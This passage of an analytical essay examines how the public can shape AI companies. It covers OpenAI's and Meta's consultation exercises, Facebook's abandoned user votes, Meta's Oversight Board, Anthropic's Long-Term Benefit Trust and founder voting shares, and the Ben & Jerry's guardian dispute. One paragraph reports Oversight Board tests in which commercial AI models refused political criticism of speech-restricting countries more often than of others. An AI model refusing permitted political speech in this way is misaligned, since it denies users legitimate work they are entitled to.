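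The summary also describes two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. One was to let the model write political content tailored to particular audiences, which many participants wanted. OpenAI refused because it feared that people would use the model to target individual voters on a large scale. Participants had judged one response at a time, so the survey could not show them the effects of a campaign sending a million such messages. This is a sound reason to let somebody overrule the survey, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI, which also sells the model, should be the one to do it.

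A large share of participants supported the other proposal, which was to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to permit this but put the change off until it had done more work on safeguards. Seven weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, was defending a decision to go ahead, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. Because the company and the participants wanted the same thing, it is hard to tell from this episode how much influence the participants had. OpenAI's own judgment of when it was ready affected the timing more than their views did.

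OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants to check that it had understood them. It lists this as a limitation of the exercise and also notes that people may not see a largely automated process as legitimate.

OpenAI's staff still write the Model Spec, and members of the public have no seat in the group that approves it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The company says many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, which it receives through forms, published criticism and organised exercises like the one in August 2025.

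### Meta's forums and the industry-wide forum

Meta took a more deliberative approach with its Community Forums, which are separate from its Oversight Board for content disputes. It ran the forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu 2025), by the lab's associate director, describes the process. The organisers recruit representative samples in several countries and send them briefing materials. Participants then talk in small groups and question experts and policymakers. Over about two years, two forums on AI chatbots and agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) brought together 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India.

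This method addresses a weakness in the other two companies' exercises. Anthropic's participants voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them, and OpenAI's ranked responses alone. Siu, who has organised hundreds of similar events, says that deliberation makes people better informed and better able to weigh trade-offs. She reports that participants in the Meta forums were open to various uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed about them. That finding gives a company general guidance but leaves it much freedom, and Siu does not identify a product decision that Meta changed as a result.

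In 2025 the Stanford lab announced an industry-wide forum on AI agents, to begin that autumn, with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal taking part. It was meant to show the companies what users want from agents and to support common industry standards. A clear advantage of a shared forum is that a company acting on the results knows its rivals have heard them too. But most of these companies are better known for using AI in their products than for building frontier models. The stated subject was also how to develop agents responsibly, so the decision to develop them had apparently already been made.

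### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues argue that exercises like these run into a participatory ceiling, a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model that its developer intends for almost every use. They judged existing efforts with a framework from a 2023 survey by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, which examined 80 research papers on participatory AI. The framework covers why an organiser wants participation, which decisions are open, who takes part and in what form. On each point, a project may consult people, include them in particular design choices, collaborate with them on the options, or give them ownership of the whole process. Delgado and colleagues found that most projects only consulted people.

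By this measure, public constitutions do somewhat better on aims and on who takes part, since the organisers want a range of people to express their values. They do worse on what is open to decision, because participants cannot decide whether a company develops the model, what other data it learns from or how people may use it. Participants also have no guarantee that their contributions will change the model's behaviour.

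Suresh and colleagues give two causes for the ceiling. The first is corporate control. Companies exist mainly to protect their shareholders' interests, and they may see an independent community board as a source of bad publicity or regulatory trouble. The second is that useful participation depends on knowledge of a particular setting, and these models aren't tied to one. A schoolteacher can say a good deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she has much less to go on if a company asks her whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

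The second cause is persuasive for decisions about how a model behaves, but it seems weaker for upstream decisions about what a model is built for. Whether a company should build a model to automate AI research, for example, is a single, fairly definite question. People would need technical advice to answer it, but they would not need to imagine every classroom and clinic that might use the model. For these decisions, the limit probably depends more on who controls the company, and the law could change that.

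Their remedy is to let people participate in what is built on top of the general-purpose model. Patient groups, for example, could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to adapt a model that transcribes medical appointments, and audit the adapted model for errors. Each clinic and its patients would decide whether to use the tool. This would give people real power over something they know well, including the power to refuse it, but the original developer could still build whatever it liked.

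Another of their examples concerns an earlier stage of development, the choice of training data. Newsrooms and writers would jointly assert copyright in their work and negotiate a licence with AI companies. If the courts upheld their claims, a developer could not simply ignore them when choosing its training data. The example is hypothetical, but the writers' power would come from property rights that the company did not grant.

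### Participation-washing and the legibility trap

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for participation that makes a project look democratic without changing who holds power. Mona Sloane and colleagues, whose work Suresh and colleagues draw on, distinguish asking people for their preferences from a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether to build a system at all. They also count training a model on users' data without consent or pay as a form of participation, though a poor one. Organisers who sincerely want to learn from a consultation may still give the company an unearned reputation for sharing power.

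*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that such exercises change so little because of what it calls the legibility trap. An institution can account only for the input it records, and it usually chooses the categories for recording it before anyone speaks. The objections that would constrain it most, such as a demand to abandon the project, tend not to fit those categories.

The evidence comes from 22 documents about three American public programmes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use an algorithm to estimate the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county's account of its community engagement mentions six meetings about the project, but the people it consulted were professionals such as caseworkers, service providers and a judge. None of the documents lists families whose data the algorithm uses as participants. At the meetings, presenters answered questions about whether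 the tool would collect new data. The documents record no discussion of whether it should treat poverty as a sign of risk, which affected families objected to when they spoke to researchers elsewhere.

No one has tested this argument inside an AI company, so applying it there is an inference. Still, the format of Anthropic's exercise fits the description. Every principle had to take the form "Choose the response that...", which cannot express an objection to building the model. The moderators had a practical reason to remove statements they could not use in training, and the resulting constitution contained nothing about who should have the model. A company could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing and answering the proposals that fell outside its question.

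Better records alone would not make the answers binding. The paper found that the public gained some real control in Oakland, California, where the city council must approve any surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must first consider advice from a privacy commission outside the police department and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. The city must also report every year on the technology it uses. These rules were in place before any particular proposal came up, and the city has to justify the technology. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had asked for.

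### The case for consultation

A company can consult a thousand people online without amending its charter or waiting for a legislature, and it can do so again when its models change. Binding arrangements are slower to set up and harder to correct if they go wrong. Members of the public can also raise points that a company's staff missed. Anthropic's employees, for example, wrote a constitution with no specific principle on access for people with disabilities, and a sample of the public supplied one.

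The model trained on principles from a thousand members of the public performed about as well as the one trained on the experts' text, and its behaviour changed in ways that broadly matched what people had asked for. The training required close help from the engineers who invented the method, so an outside body could not easily have done it alone. But if a law ever required a company to follow a publicly written constitution, the company would find it hard to argue that this was impossible.

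Written rules also give the public something to argue about. The Collective Intelligence Project chose Constitutional AI partly because its principles are in plain language, which makes them easier to oversee than thousands of separate judgments by paid raters. OpenAI similarly argues that publishing the Model Spec lets readers tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a fault or a deliberate choice. Readers can then object to the rule itself or to the model's failure to follow it, but OpenAI still decides whether to act.

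These benefits depend on companies continuing to consult the public and being willing to listen. Siu strongly supports consultation but thinks voluntary experiments are not enough. She wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage companies to deliberate with the public routinely.

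## Facebook's user votes and Meta's Oversight Board

A company can go further than consulting people by promising in advance to do what they decide. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has made this promise twice. From 2009 to 2012 it let users vote on the rules of its site, and since 2020 it has let a panel of outside experts, the Oversight Board, overrule it on individual posts.

### The promise of 2009

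In February 2009, a change to Facebook's terms of use let the company keep using people's information after they had left the site. The American privacy organisation EPIC reported that about 150,000 users joined a protest group (*88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights*, 2012). Facebook withdrew the change, then announced that users could comment and vote on the replacement and on later policy changes (Facebook, 2009). A vote would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active registered users took part.

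The announcement excluded upstream product decisions from Facebook's promise. The company would go on making "independent decisions about the timing and rollout of products", without user comments or votes.

Facebook wrote the voting rule into its contract with users, the *Statement of Rights and Responsibilities* (2009). The December version required the company to hold a vote whenever more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change, so users could force a vote that management did not want. It defined active users as those who had logged in during the previous 30 days. It also let Facebook make changes for "legal or administrative reasons" after giving notice, without taking comments or holding a vote.

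Users could take disputes to the courts in Santa Clara County, California, though the contract capped Facebook's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid it in the past year, whichever was greater. On paper, a user could have sued if Facebook had ignored the result of a binding vote. No vote ever reached the threshold for a binding result, so no court had to rule on such a claim.

Before the first vote took place, five computer scientists at the University of Cambridge called the plan "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009). They objected that Facebook gave no reason for choosing the 30 per cent threshold, and that it would write the options, run the ballot and decide how prominently to advertise it. They also worried that Facebook could keep proposing changes until users grew tired of voting, and that it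 could define "active" however it liked. The contract later defined the term, which largely answered that last complaint.

### Three votes

Facebook drafted twelve sets of changes between 2009 and 2012 and put three of them to a vote. In this table, the votes needed are 30 per cent of users at the time.

| Vote | Users | Votes needed | Votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | About 600,000 | 74 per cent for the new documents |
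| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 87 per cent for keeping the old ones |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 318 million | 668,872 | 88 per cent for keeping the old ones |

The turnout threshold was about 100 times the number of votes cast in 2009, nearly 800 times the number cast in June 2012, and 475 times the number cast that December. To win the last vote, users would have needed a turnout roughly equal to the population of the United States.

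In April 2009 users chose between the old terms and the new documents, which included the voting system. Facebook said it would disregard its 30 per cent threshold this once and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Computerworld's *Votes are in* reported that Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would consider lowering the threshold. The threshold was still the same three years later.

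The June 2012 vote concerned a revised data policy and revised terms. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student and privacy campaigner, set up a website that helped users post the 7,000 comments needed. Voters rejected the changes, but Facebook adopted them within hours of the vote closing, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored*.

That November Facebook proposed to abolish voting. Elliot Schrage, its vice-president for public policy, argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that triggering votes by the number of comments had encouraged quantity over quality. He promised webcasts and a way to put questions to the chief privacy officer instead. The Daily Dot reported that more than 20,000 comments forced a vote on the proposal. The ballot combined the end of voting with other changes, including one on sharing data with Instagram, and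 users had to accept or reject the whole package. They rejected it by 589,141 votes to 79,731. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), Schrage noted that fewer than 1 per cent of users had voted, which made the result advisory, and announced that the changes would take effect that day.

### Why the promise failed

Facebook set a voting threshold that rose as the site gained users. It was 52.5 million votes in February 2009, according to Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?*, and six times that by the end of 2012. The number of comments needed to trigger a vote stayed at 7,000. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that as the site grew, it became easier to force a vote but harder to win one.

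Some minimum turnout was reasonable, since without one a few hundred thousand motivated people could have set the rules for a billion. But Facebook applied its minimum unevenly, waiving it in 2009, when voters agreed with the company, and relying on it twice in 2012, when they did not. Other rules would have dealt with low turnout better. The Eastlake referendum counted only the votes cast, and under that rule Facebook's users would have kept their right to vote. The company could also have put the question to a random sample, as Meta later did in its Community Forums.

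Facebook says it publicised the final vote through emails and news feeds, and Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* reports that the emails went to over a billion users. Many users still seem to have missed the vote. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, analysed 5,269 comments that users posted around that time. Some commenters had found the notice in a spam folder or secondary inbox, sometimes after voting had closed. The comments cannot show how common this was, because they come only from people who cared enough to write.

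Engelmann and colleagues also point out that Facebook knew how to raise turnout. In an experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections, messages showing that people had voted increased turnout, but Facebook used nothing like them for its own ballots. Better publicity would probably have helped, but it is hard to believe it could have multiplied turnout by 475. The subject was also dull. The Los Angeles Times estimated it took an hour of eye-strain to work out how the two 2009 documents differed.

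The more basic weakness was that Facebook could amend the document containing the voting rule. The amendment procedure also covered that rule, so users voted on whether to keep it. An overwhelming majority of voters chose to keep it, but too few people voted to meet the threshold, so the result was only advisory. A draft of Facebook's principles that VentureBeat printed in 2009 called for "a system of voting" on amendments. By 2016, the same principle in Facebook's published version mentioned only notice and comment.

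Facebook had a better argument for the repeal than its complaint about comments. Schrage (2012), in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, observed that regulators now did much of what the votes had been for. Facebook had agreed to regular privacy audits in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and the Irish data protection authority had also audited it. Regulators can compel a company in ways that its users never could, but they enforce the law and do not ask users which lawful policies they prefer.

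None of the three votes changed what Facebook did. The protest of February 2009, which had no formal power at all, did.

### How the Oversight Board works

Facebook announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after a scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data and criticism of Facebook's failure to deal with hate speech in Myanmar. The Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its members are experts from around the world, and users do not elect them. Under the 2019 charter, Facebook picked the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other early members. Trustees formally appoint members to three-year terms and can dismiss them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases.

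Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years. Meta committed $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022, and in 2024 at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

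A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision about a post, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses which cases to hear. It can order Meta to restore a post, remove it or put a warning screen over it, and Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. Meta has made legal commitments to comply, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*. It is less clear who could take Meta to court if it refused. The Board says Meta has kept its commitments, which would mean this question hasn't been tested.

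The Board had issued more than 200 of these rulings by May 2026, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). People post billions of items on Meta's services every day.

The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, either in a ruling or in a separate advisory opinion. Meta has to answer in public, but it may say no. How often it says yes depends on what one counts:

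- The five-year report says that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations.
- An earlier summary, the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, gives 74 per cent of 317, but this includes work in progress and things that Meta said it was already doing.
- In September 2026 the Oversight Board's home page gave 60 per cent of "250+" recommendations as implemented or in progress.

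The 75 per cent figure probably uses the annual report's broad definition, and the share of recommendations that Meta adopted in full because the Board asked must be lower. In all of the figures, a change in the wording of a notice counts the same as a change in what billions of people may post.

Although Meta is free to ignore the Board's advice, some of it has had more effect than any ruling on a single post could. Meta's rules treated the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", as praise whenever it appeared near a name on the company's list of dangerous people and groups. As a result, Meta took down more posts over this word than over any other. The Board advised Meta to stop removing such posts automatically. After Meta had adopted most of that advice, the Board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word was 19.5 per cent higher.

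### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Users would write "community notes" on misleading posts to replace the fact-checks. Zuckerberg said earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship".

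The change affected far more posts than the Board had ever ruled on, and the Board had no power to stop it. In April it criticised Meta for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, and urged it to consider the possible harm. Later that year the Board agreed to give an advisory opinion on extending community notes to other countries, according to Turner's (2026) report for Meta, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. By then Meta had decided the matter in the United States, and the Board could only advise on how to extend the new system elsewhere.

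Because of this limit, the public had no binding say, directly or through the Board, in the largest change to Meta's rules since the Board began. One can defend the limit on the grounds that a Board veto over all of Meta's moderation policy would have moved the decision from one unelected group to another.

### The Board and AI in 2026

AI has increased the Board's work but not its power. In March 2026 it ruled on an AI-generated video that falsely showed heavy damage in the Israeli city of Haifa. The Board decided that Meta should have labelled the video as high-risk AI content and called for a new set of rules on such material, according to The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war*. The decision on the video was binding, but the call for new rules was only advice. In September the Board issued further decisions on deepfakes (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes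 are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). Meta had 60 days to respond, and it had not agreed to many of the Board's earlier recommendations on AI labels.

The Board has also begun to examine AI models. In July it published tests of ten commercial models from six providers. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14 per cent for countries that protect it better, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. In October the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board has no authority over any of these models, and it examines how they behave rather than what they are built for.

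Board members would like to work formally with AI companies. Tolomia reported that this would require changes to the Board's governing legal documents, and that Meta had not moved the idea forward as of May.

Meta's support for the Board has weakened. According to sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. In May the Board announced enough new money to keep going through 2028. CNA reported the amount as $13 million, which is less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 commitment. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza presented the payment as a renewal of Meta's commitment.

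### Promises a company can take back

The Board has outlasted the user votes partly because Meta cannot abolish it alone. Meta, the trustees and a majority of the Board must all agree to amend the charter, whereas Facebook could repeal the voting rule by itself as long as turnout stayed low. The trust adds some protection, since the Board could rebuke Meta in April 2025 without risking the money already in its account. But Meta never promised to fund the Board forever, so it can let the money run out without breaking the charter.

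A company could bind itself more firmly by funding oversight decades in advance, or by giving an outsider a veto over any repeal. Both would make mistakes harder to correct. A user veto over changes to Facebook's voting rule in 2009 might have made lowering the 30 per cent threshold as hard as abolishing the vote. The Board's charter has this drawback, because the consent requirement that protects the Board from Meta also lets Meta stop it from taking on AI companies.

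Meta's promises have also been easiest to keep when little money was at stake. Restoring one post costs almost nothing, and losing a vote on the wording of its terms would have cost Facebook more, though probably not a great deal. An AI developer could copy the Oversight Board at little expense by letting outsiders rule on whether its chatbot should have refused a particular request, but a binding veto over a training run would put billions of dollars at risk.

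## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and the Ben and Jerry's precedent

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on a post but has no say in which models Meta builds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is much closer to such decisions because it elects company directors, who have the legal authority to decide whether to train a model, what it is for and how fast to go. The trust is a mission guardian, meaning a person or body with the power to put a company's stated mission above its investors' wishes.

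### Why Anthropic created the trust

In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate law makes directors answer to stockholders alone. Stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over terms. The general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot demand payment for harm from the company's products. Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be unusually large, and it thought the law had not yet adapted. As a public benefit corporation, it could weigh the public's interests, but its directors were still not accountable to the public.

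Anthropic's remedy was to create a new kind of stockholder, a trust that holds a special class of stock, Class T, which now consists of one share. The share pays the trust nothing and carries no vote on ordinary stockholder business, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. Anthropic wanted the trustees for rare, high-stakes matters, such as making sure that managers check future models for catastrophic risks and do not put being first to market above everything else. It did not expect them to get involved in everyday commercial decisions.

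Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Two of them, Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl, ran global health and development charities. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Shah chairs the trust, and Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. One of the five places was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus in November 2026.

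### The votes before and after the listing

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The listing introduced new voting rules. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The share belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. The first confidential draft of the filing had no such share and left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

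| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | Four of seven | Three of seven on its own, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
| Who elects the other three | Common stockholders (two) and preferred investors (one) | Stockholders generally |
| Founders' special voting share | None | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |

The Class A shares, including those the public can buy, carry the remaining 49.9 per cent of the vote. The founders own some of these too, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6 per cent of the total vote, or about 11 per cent for the seven. If they all vote the same way, they have about 61 per cent. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but their shares are Class N, which has no general vote.

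Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide how to cast the Class F share's votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

**The seventh seat.** Zinner counts four directors for the trust, one of whom needs extra approval. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) instead reports that the trust elects three directors, the other stockholders elect three, and the trust nominates a seventh, whom it can appoint or remove only with the nominating committee's consent. She adds that the founders are likely to control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but that Anthropic has used an exemption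 to include its president, Daniela Amodei.

The two counts describe the same rule, but the condition matters a great deal if the trustees and the founders disagree. Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic plans a model to automate AI research and think it reckless. They could not order the company to stop, because the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They also could not dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They could replace their own three directors with opponents of the project, but they would still need the seventh director's vote for a majority on the seven-member board. If that director supported the project, the trustees could not remove him or her unless the committee agreed.

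The founders can choose three directors, but they too cannot fill the seventh seat alone, because the trust must nominate the candidate. So the deciding vote will probably belong to someone both sides found acceptable at the time of the appointment.

An empty trust seat could help the founders win board votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in October 2026 because a director had resigned in May. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. Three trust directors could therefore have opposed a project and still lost to the other three directors. If the new charter keeps the tie-break, the nominating committee could help the founders by rejecting the trust's nominees.

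### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not want a mistake in its design to be permanent. In 2023 it expected most changes to need the trustees' agreement. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without that agreement. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained seats.

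AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an earlier version of the charter and found that one way to change the trust began with a majority of the founders' voting stock. From November 2025 a stricter requirement applied, which Longterm Wiki gives as either 85 per cent of the total voting power or a combination that included 75 per cent of the founders' stock.

Anthropic then amended its charter in September 2026. Loops found nothing in the new text that allowed stockholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Loops inferred that any remaining failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

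The October prospectus seems to give this power to insiders. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders are to receive Class E shares, which the prospectus cover says vote only on "certain limited matters". The cover does not state what majority they and the founders would need. Outside investors have little hope of removing the trust by themselves, because they can't reach even a simple majority without the founders in any vote where the Class F share counts.

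The founders' extra votes have no fixed end date. They end if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, which starts a 450-day transition. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its seats, and the Class A holders would elect the rest. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, although he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

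### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Many critics expect mission guardians to give in to commercial pressure. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Anthropic's trust can hold the company to its mission only up to a point, because the trustees do not run the company and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's long-term commitments also put it under considerable pressure. Zinner reports that they total about $900 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure. Directors who wanted to build fewer models would still have to pay for most of it.

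Anthropic would reply that it wanted the trustees to give directors someone besides investors to answer to, not to manage anything themselves. By that standard the trust has some power, since three directors owe their seats to it alone and the founders cannot fill the seventh without its nomination. But it acts mainly by choosing people, which works slowly, and the founders can frustrate it at the point where it would matter most. The trust therefore could not reliably stop a project that the founders were determined to pursue.

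Two Harvard scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians can also do too much. They studied companies that raise money from investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. These guardians choose their own successors and were not appointed by investors. Fried and Reiter call them agents without principals because they answer only to themselves. A company can reward managers for profit, but it has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that well. Without a boss or a suitable incentive, guardians may harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and their main example is Ben & Jerry's.

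### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for their progressive politics. When Unilever, the consumer-goods group, bought the company in 2000, it agreed to give Ben & Jerry's a separate board controlled by independent directors, who would choose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

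For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. They considered selling the ice cream there inconsistent with the social mission.

Opponents of the decision boycotted Unilever and Ben & Jerry's, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. An activist investor got involved, and lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

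The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the old licence ran out, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, so the licensee no longer depended on Ben & Jerry's for a renewal. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, so the guardians' decisions could no longer hurt the rest of the group. One of three lawsuits between the directors and Unilever was still under way in May 2026.

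### How far three companies can support the argument

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where the controlling body's mission fits well with investors' interests, and Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no outside investors to override. The exclusions make sense, because a guardian at an AI company may have to turn down very profitable work. But excluding these companies leaves only two breakdowns to learn from, one at Ben & Jerry's and one at OpenAI, whose board briefly dismissed its chief executive in 2023. Two cases are enough to show that guardians can cause serious damage, but not that they do so more often than ordinary boards, which also make ruinous decisions.

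The Ben & Jerry's case also supports more than one conclusion. The arrangement lasted about 20 years without a public breakdown, longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. Unilever's losses came during the dispute, but it sells many other products, so the dispute may not have caused all of them. The directors had enough power to start the dispute, but they failed in their aim partly because Unilever could bypass them. One could conclude either that guardians should have less power or that they need firmer control over the decisions they are responsible for.

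Anthropic's trustees are also further from daily business than the Ben & Jerry's directors were. They choose some of Anthropic's directors, who might cancel a licence or announce a boycott, but cannot do either themselves. Fried and Reiter, writing before the listing, suggest that Anthropic may have avoided a similar breakdown because a supermajority of stockholders could fire the trustees. If founders and employees now hold that power, it protects outside investors much less.

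Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The paper doesn't claim that guardians always fail, and it says that guardians at OpenAI might turn out to do neither too little nor too much. Its warning to investors seems reasonable on this evidence, but its prediction that few companies will choose fully protected guardians is more speculative. Anyone can check its point about accountability against the rules for appointing and removing guardians, so that point doesn't depend on the number of cases.

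### Whether the public can appoint, instruct or sue a trustee

Members of the public have no part in choosing Anthropic's trustees, and the trustees need not consult them. The trust's stated purpose requires trustees to see that Anthropic balances its stockholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, but those people have no evident way to enforce this.

In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can take a trustee to court. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries in that sense, so the right to enforce it depends largely on the document that created it. As the trust's designers described it in 2023, that document lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. A translator who loses work to Claude is affected by Anthropic's conduct but belongs to neither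 group.

The listing did reduce the stake that stockholders need to sue the directors over that balance. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. That was about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the closing price on 20 November, which a pension fund could easily afford. But the suit would be against the directors, not the trustees.

### A trust whose trustees the public chooses

The trust already has much of what it needs to give the public a say, because somebody has to choose its trustees every year. A panel of 150 people selected by lot could choose them instead of the sitting trustees. Candidates would still need relevant expertise and could have no financial stake in Anthropic. The panel would question them in public, appoint five and dismiss any trustee who ignored the trust's purpose. Because terms last only a year, the panel could replace all the existing trustees within a year.

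This first step might not require any change to the company's charter. The rules for choosing trustees appear to be in the trust agreement, and in 2023 Anthropic expected that the trustees and the board could agree between themselves on most adjustments to the trust. The panel's influence on a new model would still be weak, because it would choose trustees, who would choose some of the directors, who would oversee the managers who decide what to build.

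A binding say over upstream decisions would need at least three changes to the charter:

- The trust would fill the seventh seat without the nominating committee's consent, so that it really did elect a majority of the board.
- Anthropic would need the trust's consent before starting certain projects, such as any training run above a set cost. The September 2026 charter required the company to notify the trust in advance of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but notice is not a veto.
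- Nobody could repeal these rules, or use a failsafe against the trust, without the panel's agreement.

The trust agreement would also have to let panel members, or a public official acting for them, go to court if the trustees or the company broke the rules. Without that right, the panel would depend on Anthropic's willingness to comply.

The founders could refuse all of this, because they can normally defeat a charter amendment with their Class F share alone. They might accept a panel that chose trustees but reject one that could block a training run, since a long veto might cost investors far more than Unilever lost. Investors might reasonably object too, because they bought their shares under different rules.

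Fried and Reiter say the guardians have no one to answer to. A panel would change that, but the guardians could still do too much, because panel members would not bear the consequences of a bad decision either. Anthropic would also have to choose between an American panel and a worldwide one.

Even a well-designed panel would govern only one company. Fried and Reiter expect competitors without guardians to take whatever profitable work a guarded company gives up. If Anthropic's panel blocked a model designed to automate AI research, another developer might build it anyway. The panel could at best delay such a model, unless Anthropic's rivals faced similar limits.

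## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

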